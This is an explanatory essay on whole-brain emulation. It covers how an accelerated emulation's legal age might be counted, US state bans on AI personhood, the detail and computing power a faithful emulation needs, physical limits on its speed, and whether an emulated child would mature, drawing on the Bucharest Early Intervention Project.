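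In *Age change, official age and fairness in health*, Lippert-Rasmussen and Petersen offer a way to avoid the charge of deception. The state could give each citizen an "official age" that is not tied to a date of birth. It would equal calendar age by default, but officials could grant a different one without making the register false. Ana's entry could then keep her real birth date and list an official age of 20.

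Lippert-Rasmussen and Petersen nevertheless reject using official age to allocate scarce medical treatment. They imagine two groups of patients who each need an organ and would gain ten good years from it. Everybody has an official age of 50, but the first group are really 70 and the second really 40. It seems unfair to ignore that the first group have already had 30 more good years than the second.

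In *Age change in healthcare settings*, Räsänen agrees about the organs but denies that calendar age is what matters. Suppose two patients are both 50, but one has just woken from a 30-year coma. The other has had 30 more good years, so fairness favours the coma patient. He concludes that the state should use direct information about how people have lived when it is available, and age when it isn't.

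Ben's 50 years in storage are much like the coma. If engineers had only enough power to keep running either Ben or an emulation that had lived through all of its 80 years, the same reasoning would favour Ben. So even in the setting where the critics defend the calendar, they defend it as a proxy for experienced life.

### What counts as birth

The calendar view needs a date to count from. For biological people that is the date of birth, though the way of counting from it can vary. South Koreans traditionally counted a newborn as one year old and added a year every 1 January, so a baby born on 31 December turned two the next day. In June 2023 the country adopted the international method for most official purposes, and people's official ages fell by a year or two. Military service and the sale of alcohol still go by year of birth, so everyone born in the same year reaches the age limit at the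 same time. Lawmakers can evidently use different counts for different purposes, as long as they agree on the starting event.

A person's legal age depends on which event the law counts from, as frozen embryos show. In July 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a boy from an embryo that had been in storage since 1994. His legal age runs from 2025, and nobody thinks it should run from 1994. Storage before birth adds nothing to a person's age, but all time after birth counts, even time spent in a coma. Whether Ben's 50 years in storage should count therefore depends on whether he had already been born when they began.

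At least four events could count as an emulation's birth. The table shows how old the people in the earlier examples would be under each.

| | Birth of the original person | Scan | First run of any emulation from the scan | Start of this particular copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben, a year after restarting | 81 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben's new copy | 81 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Clara | 26 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

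Counting an emulation's age from the original person's birth is the simplest choice, because the birth certificate already exists. This rule fits Ben's case if we regard him as the man who was scanned. It lets him sign a contract as soon as he restarts, and it also lets his million copies vote.

Counting from the start of each copy would close that loophole, since every new copy would have to wait 18 years to vote. But Ben would be a legal infant with 30 years of adult memories, unable to rent computer time or refuse a change to his software. An operator could also evade the rule by running each new copy for one second and storing it until it came of age. Counting from the scan has the advantage that the scan happens only once, but it would also make Ben a newborn on that day.

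Each of these is an event with a date that an official could record, so the Dutch court's point about accurate registers gives no reason to prefer one over another. The choice depends partly on whether a copy inherits its original's past and partly on the purpose of the limit. Counting from the start of each copy makes some sense for votes, where the danger is a sudden increase in voters. It makes very little sense for contracts, where the question is whether Ben understands what he is signing.

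### Whether an emulation could have a legal age

All of this assumes that an emulation would be a legal person, because an age of majority can apply only to legal persons. Liebman explains that, on the most widely accepted theory, a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, so companies and even ships can qualify. Personhood alone does not give something a legal age, since a company can sign contracts on the day it is founded.

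Some American states have ruled out personhood for artificial intelligence in advance, as Idaho did in 2022. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* prohibits granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects", though companies keep theirs. The bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had to change "animals" in the first draft to "nonhuman animals" because humans are animals too, but nobody made a similar correction for human minds running on computers.

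The section does not define artificial intelligence, so Ana could argue that her intelligence is natural and only the hardware is artificial, since engineers copied her mind from a child's brain and did not design it. She could also argue that the section bans *granting* personhood, and that she has had hers since birth. That argument works only if she is the same person as the girl in the scanner. A court might also treat her as an inanimate object, although that description fits the computer better than the mind running on it.

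The Utah Legislature's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) rules out one of these arguments, because it forbids courts and other public bodies to recognise personhood in artificial intelligence as well as to grant it. It too leaves "artificial intelligence" undefined. It defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*, which seems to exclude Ana, but this definition matters only for the last item on the list of things that cannot be persons, "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Taxonomic domains are the broadest groups into which biologists sort living things. If Ana does not belong to one, the item does not apply to her, and if she does, she presumably belongs as a human. So in Utah as well, her case would depend mainly on the terms "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate object".

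Judges often settle unclear wording by looking at what legislators intended, which would probably hurt her case. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* finds that the sponsors in both states wanted to reserve personhood for *Homo sapiens*. Nichols said that "we don't want our children to be inferior to artificial intelligences". But the debates Liebman describes were about rivers, farm animals and robots, so a judge could doubt that the legislators meant to take rights away from somebody's scanned child.

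Newer bills would give courts less room to recognize an emulation as a person. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly enough to cover any program or device "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning. A successful emulation of a human brain would almost certainly meet that definition. The bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would do the same, and it excludes any AI system from its definition of a person. Under a law like Ohio's, the state's courts would have to treat Ana as not being in pain even if she were.

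Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The bill's sponsor compared AI to a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The number of states with such laws is uncertain. The Regulatory Review counts North Dakota among them, but Liebman found that legislators removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) says Tennessee's governor signed a ban in April, but The Regulatory Review still listed the state's bill as pending in June.

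If such a law covered Ana, legislators could still protect her in other ways, much as they protect animals from cruelty without making them persons. But she could not own property or sue in her own name, and she would never come of age, even after experiencing 790 years.

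## What a faithful emulation has to simulate, and how fast it can run

Ana can live through ten years in 36.5 days only if a computer can run a whole human brain a hundred times faster than biology does. Its speed depends on how much biology the model includes. A model with simplified neurons needs far less computing than one that simulates the chemistry inside every cell, so it runs faster on the same machine. But if the model leaves out too much, it may not behave like Ana, or may never grow up.

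### From parts list to person

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom list nine criteria for success, from an inventory of the brain's parts to the survival of a particular person.

| Level | Name | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components down to some size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of one brain |
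| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the scan has a matching entry |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The model produces basic brain activity, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic emulation | It shows the full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual emulation | Its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's, and it keeps most of the person's memories and skills |
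| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | It can fill a human role, such as a job, and at best people who knew the original cannot tell the difference |
| 6b | Mind emulation | It is conscious in the way the original was |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | It is the original person, or a continuation of them |

The first three levels are only preparation, and Sandberg and Bostrom do not count them as emulations. They set level 6 aside because consciousness and identity are so hard to test. But the arguments about Ana's age need level 6. Her toothache matters for her own sake only if she reaches 6b, and her claim to the birth certificate of the girl who was scanned depends on 6c. An engineer could show that she had reached level 5 without settling whether she had reached 6b or 6c.

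Sandberg and Bostrom also give a formal definition of emulation. Suppose a brain is in state *x*(*t*) at time step *t* and receives input *I*. Its next state and its output are

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

where *f* is the rule by which the state changes and *g* is the rule that turns the state into behaviour. A model with its own rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if it starts in nearly the same state, gets the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states.

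No model of a brain is likely to meet this definition for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences in their starting state grow until the outcomes no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation's behavior would still diverge from the original's, but it would remain something the original might have done.

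This makes it hard to check an emulation by comparing it with the original moment by moment. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, recommend a large set of tests instead. They use "fidelity" to mean how closely the emulation's characteristics match the person's. Some of their tests compare patterns of firing in the network. Others are psychological tasks, such as remembering a figure after a delay or recalling events from the person's own life. The emulation should match the original's scores, not beat them, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

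Researchers have not agreed on which tests to use or what counts as a pass. Linssen and Koene also expect people to change once they have left their bodies, so they suggest testing an emulation as soon as it starts. That would be difficult at *k* = 100, because Ana would live through about four days in the first hour, so her testers would do better to begin at *k* = 1.

### How much detail is enough

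The roadmap divides brain models into eleven levels of detail. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain at *k* = 1, and of the years in which a million dollars might first buy it. The earlier year assumes that prices follow the trend for supercomputers, and the later year assumes that they follow the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year |
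|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level modules for processing information | No estimate | – |
| 2 | Connections between brain regions | No estimate | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons and the state of their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
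| 7 | Also proteins and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | No estimate | – |

The figures come from simple multiplication. At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. If updating one compartment takes 1,000 operations and the computer does this 10,000 times per simulated second, the total is

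10¹⁵ × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10²² operations per second

Sandberg and Bostrom call these numbers debatable, and each is at best correct to within a factor of ten or so.

Modellers can stop at one of the upper levels only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation, meaning that the behaviour of a system's large, slow parts doesn't depend on the details of its small, fast parts. In a computer, for example, you can predict what a program will do from the ones and zeros without tracking individual electrons. Turbulent water lacks scale separation because small eddies affect large ones, so a reliable prediction has to include the small eddies.

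If the brain is like a computer, modellers can summarise the details below some level. They might replace the chemistry of a synapse with a few numbers for its strength and recent use, or track the concentration of a substance without tracking its molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is impossible if the brain is like turbulent water at every scale. As a reason for caution, they mention that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision. This shows that a model should include single neurons, but not that it has to include single molecules.

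At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, the organisers informally asked participants which level an emulation would need. Most favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models, and two thought early emulations might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. John Fiala thought level 4 was the least that could capture an individual brain, but that an emulation would probably need level 6 or below to capture everything neurons do. The group was small and already interested in the project, so the poll is mainly of historical interest.

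The dates also only estimate when a powerful enough computer will be affordable, so they don't predict when emulation will arrive. The earliest date for level 4 was 2019, and there is still no human emulation. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues now describe a more basic obstacle, a lack of data for setting the values in researchers' models.

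### Chemistry, glia and a body

A wiring map leaves out much of the brain's chemistry. Neuromodulators change how neurons respond to other signals, and they affect mood, learning and consciousness. When the roadmap appeared, scientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably have to include the effects of all of them, and of any still undiscovered. Adding another substance to the software would be fairly easy, but neuroscientists would first have to measure what it does.

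The rest of the body also acts on the brain, through hormones, nutrients, salt, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom considered it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need to simulate some of this. They estimated that about 2,000 to 2,500 small molecules are involved, and the levels of most of them change over a second or longer. A computer could therefore update them much less often than it updates the neurons.

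Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, insulate and supply neurons, but they also respond to neuromodulators and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. The roadmap rates it only "possible" that an emulation would need to include them. If it does, and if glial signalling is fine-grained, the model would need at least ten times as much storage. Processing needs would grow less, because signals in glia take seconds.

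An emulation would certainly need synapses that change. Sandberg and Bostrom say that without them it would probably be a "severely confused mind" that could not form new long-term memories. Ana could then experience ten years and remember almost none of them.

They suggest that modellers could leave out some slower changes, such as the growth of new neurons, if an emulation only had to work for a few days. Those days must be counted in the time the emulation experiences. At *k* = 100, three such days pass in 43 minutes, so a shortcut that would be harmless in a short test at normal speed could cause problems for Ana within an hour.

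An emulated brain also needs something to perceive and a body to move. People deprived of sensation or movement develop mental problems within days, so Sandberg and Bostrom would give a long-running emulation a simulated or robotic body. They would probably also include the spinal cord, which has only about 13.5 million neurons but seems to store some of what people learn about controlling their movements. An emulation given a standard spinal cord might be almost paralysed for months of experienced time while it relearned how to move.

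By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, simulating a body and its surroundings would take less than a thousandth of the computation needed for a level 4 brain. A detailed simulation of the muscles would need around 10¹⁴ operations per second, and surroundings that convince all the senses would need several times that. A simulated body can speed up along with the brain, but a robot body can't, so fast emulations would be much more comfortable in virtual worlds.

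### Koene's criticism

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, took part in the 2007 workshop but said in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser that the resulting report was not a true roadmap. He said it set out no concrete plan showing that emulation was possible and feasible. He also complained that it dealt almost entirely with scanning the brain's structure and did not explicitly address how to find out what each part does.

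Engineers call this problem system identification. They treat a component as a black box, record its input and output signals, and look for a function that turns the inputs into the outputs. They also have to decide which signals matter. With a computer chip, they would record the ones and zeros and ignore the heat. Koene wanted to divide the brain into many small pieces, identify the function of each, and connect the functions. He pointed to Ted Berger's work on an artificial version of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as evidence that the method works for a small piece.

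His criticism is partly a matter of emphasis. Sandberg and Bostrom called their document a first draft and described estimating a neuron's properties from images as the hardest and least understood step in interpreting a scan, but they hadn't worked out how to do it. They also reported experiments in which different combinations of ion channels produced the same neural activity, so a model that matches a recording may still have the wrong mechanism.

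Koene guessed that no single level of detail would work throughout the brain. He told Muehlhauser that the timing of neurons' firing would often be enough, but that modellers would need finer detail in some places, for example to distinguish types of receptor. He accepted scale separation with that reservation. He thought the brain should be easier to copy because it does a lot to make its signals reliable, for example by using many neurons for the same message.

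The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis has argued that no computer could reproduce consciousness, because its most important features come from unpredictable interactions among billions of cells. Koene replied that Nicolelis had no evidence that it matters whether the interacting parts are cells or components of an emulation. Although a chaotic system is unpredictable in practice, a computer can still run a model that is chaotic in the same way.

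Koene estimated that the first emulation of a fruit fly's brain was at least 15 to 17 years away, which would be 2029 to 2031 at the earliest. The Allen Institute's estimate is three to eight years from 2026, or 2029 to 2034.

### Worms, flies, fish and mice

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a threshold that a model has to pass before it counts as an emulation at all. They rate models on seven scales:

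- accuracy of the wiring
- share of the brain's neurons included
- variety of cell types
- how far connections can change
- detail within each neuron
- neuromodulation
- time resolution

Brain models can be rated on scales that run from invented wiring, identical neurons and fixed connections to a complete, verified wiring map with connections that can grow and disappear. A model that reaches a set standard on these scales is called a "minimal brain emulation". It may still be a poor emulation, because faithfulness, meaning how well the model's predictions match a real brain, is measured separately. A model is called "whole brain" only if it has at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

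The table shows how far researchers had got with four animals by September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Neurons recorded at once | What models could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, from several worms | About half | Crawl in a zigzag towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for the brain | Large parts of the brain, often without separating single cells | Predict activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
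| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80%, once a second | Hold position in moving water |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, partly checked | Up to a million | Reproduce activity in parts of the visual cortex |

The roundworm is the best test of whether wiring is enough to emulate a brain, because scientists have had its wiring map since 1986. Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often spread differently from predictions based on the map, because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. Yet none of the worm models that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed included neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. The experiment's result may not fully apply to humans, because the worm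 relies unusually heavily on such signals.

Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging for people who favour simple models. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues modelled about 127,400 fly neurons and their 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The team took the connections from the wiring map and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar sensors made a feeding neuron fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right.

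That is good evidence that level 4 can capture some short chains of cause and effect, such as tasting sugar and extending the mouthparts. It is much weaker evidence that level 4 can capture a whole mind, because the team mainly tested two circuits that biologists already understood well. The model also includes hardly any neuromodulation, and its neurons stay silent until stimulated.

Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single active cells only in the outer millimetre or so of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no technology coming soon that could record every neuron in a mouse at once. Koene's method of measuring what goes in and out of each piece of the brain would therefore be very hard to apply to a whole mammal. Modellers would have to learn in smaller animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and then apply those rules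 to the mouse.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. The details still in question include proteins, glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). They recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out which details are essential. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a similar test in 2008, in which researchers would build the most detailed model they could and then simplify it until its behaviour changed noticeably.

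### Measured speeds

Large simulations of brain tissue have mostly run slower than real tissue. The table includes four from the 2000s that Sandberg and Bostrom describe and a more recent one from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Simulation | Size | Detail of each neuron | *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellar cells, 2000 | 16 main cells with 244,000 cells feeding them | 4,500 compartments in each main cell | 1/4,500 |
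| Whole-brain scale, 2005 | 100 billion neurons | Simple, with connections recalculated whenever needed | About 1/4,000,000 |
| Cortex, 2006 | 22 million neurons | 6 compartments | About 1/5,900 |
| Cortex-like network, 2007 | 8 million neurons | Simple | 1/10 |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion neurons | Simple | 1/578 |

The 2006 and 2007 simulations both used IBM Blue Gene supercomputers, but the 2007 network ran almost 600 times faster, even though it had over four times as many synapses. Its simpler neurons explain part of the difference. Its programmers also bundled the messages between processors, and its neurons fired rarely, so there was less to send.

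The cerebellum simulation is the closest of these to human scale. Yamazaki and colleagues ran it on 82,944 processing nodes of Japan's K computer. It would have to run 578,000 times faster to reach *k* = 1,000, the speed in the philosophers' examples. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, but the model had only 5.4 trillion synapses, about half a per cent of the number the roadmap assumes for a whole brain. Its connections came from statistics about typical anatomy, so it did not emulate any particular person's cerebellum.

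These figures reflect researchers' choices rather than the limits of what computers can do. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that researchers choose the size of a model to fit the machine they have, and are usually content to wait hours for a few seconds of activity. For the same reason, Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run close to *k* = 1, though more slowly if computing power was scarce. The first human emulation could then be nearer to Clara's speed than to Ana's.

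According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. One modern processor can also perform the 10¹⁴ or so operations per second needed to simulate a mouse brain with fairly simple neurons. But the simulation would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the processor they use as an example, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, has 288 gigabytes. The model would have to be split across several processors, which need time to exchange signals. For mammals, they say, memory and the links between processors are now bigger obstacles than raw processing power.

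Analogue chips, such as those in the BrainScaleS system, use circuits that behave electrically like neurons, so no processor has to calculate each step. Engineers can design these circuits to run faster than biological neurons. Linssen and Koene note that such hardware has its own sources of error, including electrical noise, small differences between components and interference between neighbouring circuits. A model that depends closely on one kind of chip may also be difficult to move to another operator's machine.

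### Detail against speed

For a computer that is large enough to hold the model, the speed factor is roughly

*k* = *C* / *D*

where *C* is the number of useful operations the computer performs per second, and *D* is the number it takes to simulate one second of brain activity. More detail increases *D* and so lowers *k*. The table applies the roadmap's estimates of *D* to an imaginary computer that performs 10²¹ operations per second.

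| Level | *D* | *k* | Experienced time in one clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 2.7 years |
| 5, electrical detail | 10²² | 1/10 | 2.4 hours |
| 6, small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1/10,000 | 8.6 seconds |

On this machine, Ana could finish her ten years in under four days at level 4, but they would take a century at level 5. Whether she runs faster or slower than a biological brain therefore depends on whether human emulation needs the electrical detail of level 5.

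The computation needed to simulate a single neuron shows why the gap is so large. Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimates of 5 operations per simulated millisecond for the simplest model of a firing neuron and 1,200 for the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents ion channels. Dividing each neuron into compartments multiplies the number of operations by another 1,000 to 10,000. A model by Eugene Izhikevich needs only 13 operations and reproduces 21 known features of how neurons fire, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley. But it has no ion channels, so modellers could not use it to directly simulate a drug or hormone that acts on one.

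Level 6 may also look worse than it is. The roadmap's figure assumes that the computer updates 10¹⁸ chemical quantities 10,000 times per simulated second. If most of them change slowly enough to need updating only once a second, the cost of those updates falls to

10¹⁸ × 1,000 × 1 = 10²¹ operations per second

which would add only a tenth to the cost of level 5. The same saving could apply to the slow changes that turn a child's brain into an adult's. It would not reduce the memory needed, though, because the computer has to store a quantity however rarely it changes. By the roadmap's estimates, level 6 takes 100 times as much memory as level 5.

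Operators can also gain speed by calculating less precisely. Linssen and Koene explain that doubling the time step roughly halves the work, so it doubles *k* on the same machine. But if the step is too long, neurons start to fire together when they shouldn't. Operators could also store each number with fewer digits or merge some of a neuron's compartments. Each of these changes might be hard to notice alone, but their effects could add up.

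Anyone who reads Ana's experienced age off a log could be misled. The log might show *k* = 100 both for a careful emulation and for one whose operators had doubled its speed by sacrificing fidelity, but the second might not have the experiences that the first would have. Linssen and Koene expect companies to offer emulations at different prices and levels of fidelity, and they see speed as one of the most obvious ways to compete. Customers could check speed with a clock, but checking fidelity would take a long series of tests that nobody has yet agreed on. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations could leave people prone to mental disorders, including new ones.

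### Physical limits on speed

Linssen and Koene say that, with enough computing power, an operator could "almost trivially" run an emulation at any speed. This is roughly true of slow emulations but less so of very fast ones, because the parts of a brain have to exchange signals, and adding processors does not make signals travel faster.

Sandberg and Bostrom calculate how far apart those processors could be. The fastest nerve fibres carry a signal across the brain in about a millisecond, and light travels 300 km in that time. At *k* = 1, then, processors more than 300 km apart would add delays that a real brain doesn't have. At higher speeds the signal has to arrive *k* times sooner, so the greatest distance is

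300 km / *k*

The computer has to fit within 3 km at *k* = 100, within 300 metres (about the size of a large data centre) at *k* = 1,000, and within 30 centimetres at *k* = 1,000,000. In practice the distances are shorter, because light travels more slowly in optical fibre than in a vacuum and each processor takes time to pass a signal on.

Nearby neurons exchange signals much faster than distant ones, so the limit is tighter for them. If the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, an emulation at *k* = 1,000 has 100 billionths of a second for each step, and light travels 30 metres in that time. Engineers would need to put closely connected neurons on the same chip or on neighbouring ones. In the 2006 cortex simulation, speed rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but at 8,192 the overhead had reached 23%. Better links between chips could allow more processors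 to be added before the overhead grows that large, but they can't remove the delay set by the speed of light.

Power and heat also rise with speed. Equally efficient hardware uses about the same energy per experienced hour at any speed, but at *k* = 1,000 it uses that energy in 3.6 seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an estimate that a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations per second would have needed tens of megawatts with 2008 technology. By their figures, such a computer could run one level 4 emulation at *k* = 1. At *k* = 1,000 the same technology would have needed tens of gigawatts, as much as a medium-sized country uses. More efficient chips would use less power, but operators would still have to remove the heat from a machine small enough for its signals to arrive on time.

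## Whether an accelerated emulation would grow up and grow old

Experienced years alone would not make Ana an adult, however fast she runs. Children grow up partly by learning and partly because their brains change on a biological timetable, and an emulation goes through only the changes that its model includes. According to *Reexamining the neurobiological correlates of subjective experience for whole-brain emulation*, a set of slides from a 2025 workshop in Stockholm, the relevant processes take from milliseconds to years. A model could be accurate over an hour but omit the slower changes, and Ana would then remain a child indefinitely.

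### How a brain matures

Young children have more synapses than they will keep. In the frontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, the number peaks in early childhood and then falls until some time in the twenties, by about 40% on some estimates. Neuroscientists call this loss synaptic pruning. The brain tends to remove connections it rarely uses, so what a child does helps determine which ones survive.

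Over the same years, glial cells wrap many nerve fibres in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. A signal takes 100 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second, but only 10 milliseconds at 10 metres per second. Myelination reaches the frontal cortex late and continues there into the twenties. In an emulation, it would appear as gradually shorter delays between neurons.

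Puberty starts in the brain but depends on the rest of the body. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, begins to release a hormone in pulses. The pituitary gland responds by releasing hormones that make the ovaries or testes produce oestrogen and testosterone. The blood carries these back to the brain, where they affect mood, motivation and the growth of connections. If Ana's model had a brain but no glands, her hypothalamus could send out its signal, but no hormones would come back in response.

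Cells also change which of their genes are active. Sex hormones work partly by switching genes on and off inside neurons, and other genes follow timetables that last for years. The roadmap includes gene activity only at level 7 and above, which is more detail than most participants in its workshop expected to need. If modellers knew the effects of this gene activity, they might leave out the genes and program the effects directly, for example by shortening certain delays a little every month the emulation experiences.

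The table gives rough durations for some of these changes. Spines are the tiny bumps on a neuron where many of its synapses sit.

| Change | In a biological brain | Clock time at *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A synapse becomes lastingly stronger | 1 hour | 36 seconds |
| A spine grows or disappears | 1 day | 14 minutes |
| A neuron's branches regrow | 3 months | 22 hours |
| Puberty | 4 years | 15 days |
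| Pruning and myelination from age 10 to 25 | 15 years | 55 days |

Neuroscientists know much less about slow changes in the brain than about fast ones. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the longest recordings of brain activity, in every species they reviewed, are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's life. Researchers have mapped the wiring of roundworms at five stages of development to see what changes as a worm grows up. Ana's laboratory could scan her brain only once, because scanning destroys it, so the laboratory would have to use other children's brains to work out how hers would have matured.

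### Three ways to build Ana

In the simplest design, the connections never change, so Ana forms no lasting memories. She can still follow a conversation for a moment or two, because ongoing brain activity can hold a few things in mind. Henry Molaison, who lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still improve with practice at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror. Ana could not improve even at that, and after 3,650 piano lessons she would play exactly as she did on the day of her scan.

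In the second design, synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, so Ana learns to play well, but her brain does not mature. Even her learning may suffer if the model only adjusts the synapses she already has. Sandberg and Bostrom note that adult neurons also gain and lose spines and branches, and they think this is probably important for learning. They expect simulating these changes to take little computing power compared with simulating the neurons' activity, but the model would have to keep track of every neuron's shape.

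The third design includes pruning, myelination and a simulated body that supplies hormones. Ana goes through puberty in about two clock weeks, and after 36.5 days she has roughly the brain of a 20-year-old. She would need another 18 clock days to reach 25, when her frontal cortex would be closer to mature.

The laboratory could also replace the simulated glands with a schedule of hormone doses. That would be easier to build, but it would let the operators decide whether and when Ana went through puberty. An operator who wanted a child performer for a hundred experienced years could leave the hormones out. This might not keep her entirely childlike, since hormones are only part of growing up. People with Kallmann syndrome do not go through a normal puberty without treatment, and some go undiagnosed into their twenties, yet they do not think like 10-year-olds.

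| | Fixed connections | Learning without growth | Full development |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memories after ten experienced years | None that last | Ten years' worth | Ten years' worth |
| Maturity of the brain | About 10 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Success criteria it could meet | Functional brain emulation (level 3) | Individual emulation (level 5), but only at first | Species-generic and individual emulation (levels 4 and 5) throughout |

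The roadmap's level 4 requires the full human capacity to learn, so an emulation with fixed connections cannot reach it. Level 4 also requires the right long-term changes. The second design would meet that requirement for the first few experienced months, when a biological 10-year-old's brain would not have changed much either, but would then fall further behind each year. Any of the three designs might be conscious (level 6b), since people who cannot form new memories still feel pain.

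Nobody could check the third design against the original, because there would be no biological teenage Ana to compare it with. The laboratory could only test whether the emulation fell within the normal range for biological 20-year-olds, which is wide. If she turned out unusually reckless, the model might be wrong, or Ana might have grown up that way in any case.

### A caregiver at normal speed

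Even a complete model would need the right surroundings, and other people are a large part of a child's surroundings. The biologist Deric Bownds explains that the brain's main structures form in a fairly constant way in the womb but keep growing after birth, when the outside world can shape them.

Suppose a parent at normal speed talks through a screen to Ana, who runs at *k* = 100. In every 100 minutes she experiences, she gets as much response as a biological child gets in one. A ten-second sentence lasts nearly 17 minutes for her. When the parent sleeps for eight hours, Ana is alone for 33 days.

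The laboratory could slow her down to *k* = 1 whenever she has company. If she spends 4 of every 24 experienced hours with a caregiver and the other 20 at *k* = 100, each experienced day takes

4 + 20/100 = 4.2 clock hours

Her average speed is then 24 / 4.2, or about 5.7, and her ten years take 21 months. Running her faster when she is alone would barely raise this average, because four hours of company in each of her days keep it below 24 / 4 = 6. The caregivers would also have to work in shifts around the clock.

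To grow up among other people at *k* = 100, Ana would need caregivers and friends who were also emulations running at that speed. Her parents could join her only by having themselves scanned, which would probably kill them.

### The Bucharest Early Intervention Project

The best evidence of what happens to children when adults respond to them too little comes from Romania. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* reports that many institutions for abandoned children have few staff and rigid schedules, and leave children alone for long periods. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to such institutions.

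*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the trial, which began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions. The children were 6 to 31 months old, averaging 22 months, and the researchers had excluded those with genetic syndromes or fetal alcohol syndrome. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign half the children to foster families and half to continued institutional care. They also recruited 72 children of similar ages who lived with their own families.

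*Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the foster children's cognitive test scores had improved by age four and a half but were still lower than those of children raised at home. Their white matter may have recovered more fully. *Associations between physical growth and general cognitive functioning in international adoptees* reports that foster children had as much white matter in the cortex as children who had never lived in an institution, while children who did not get foster care had less. White matter consists largely of myelinated fibres, so this is some evidence that myelination depends on how people treat a child as well as on a biological timetable.

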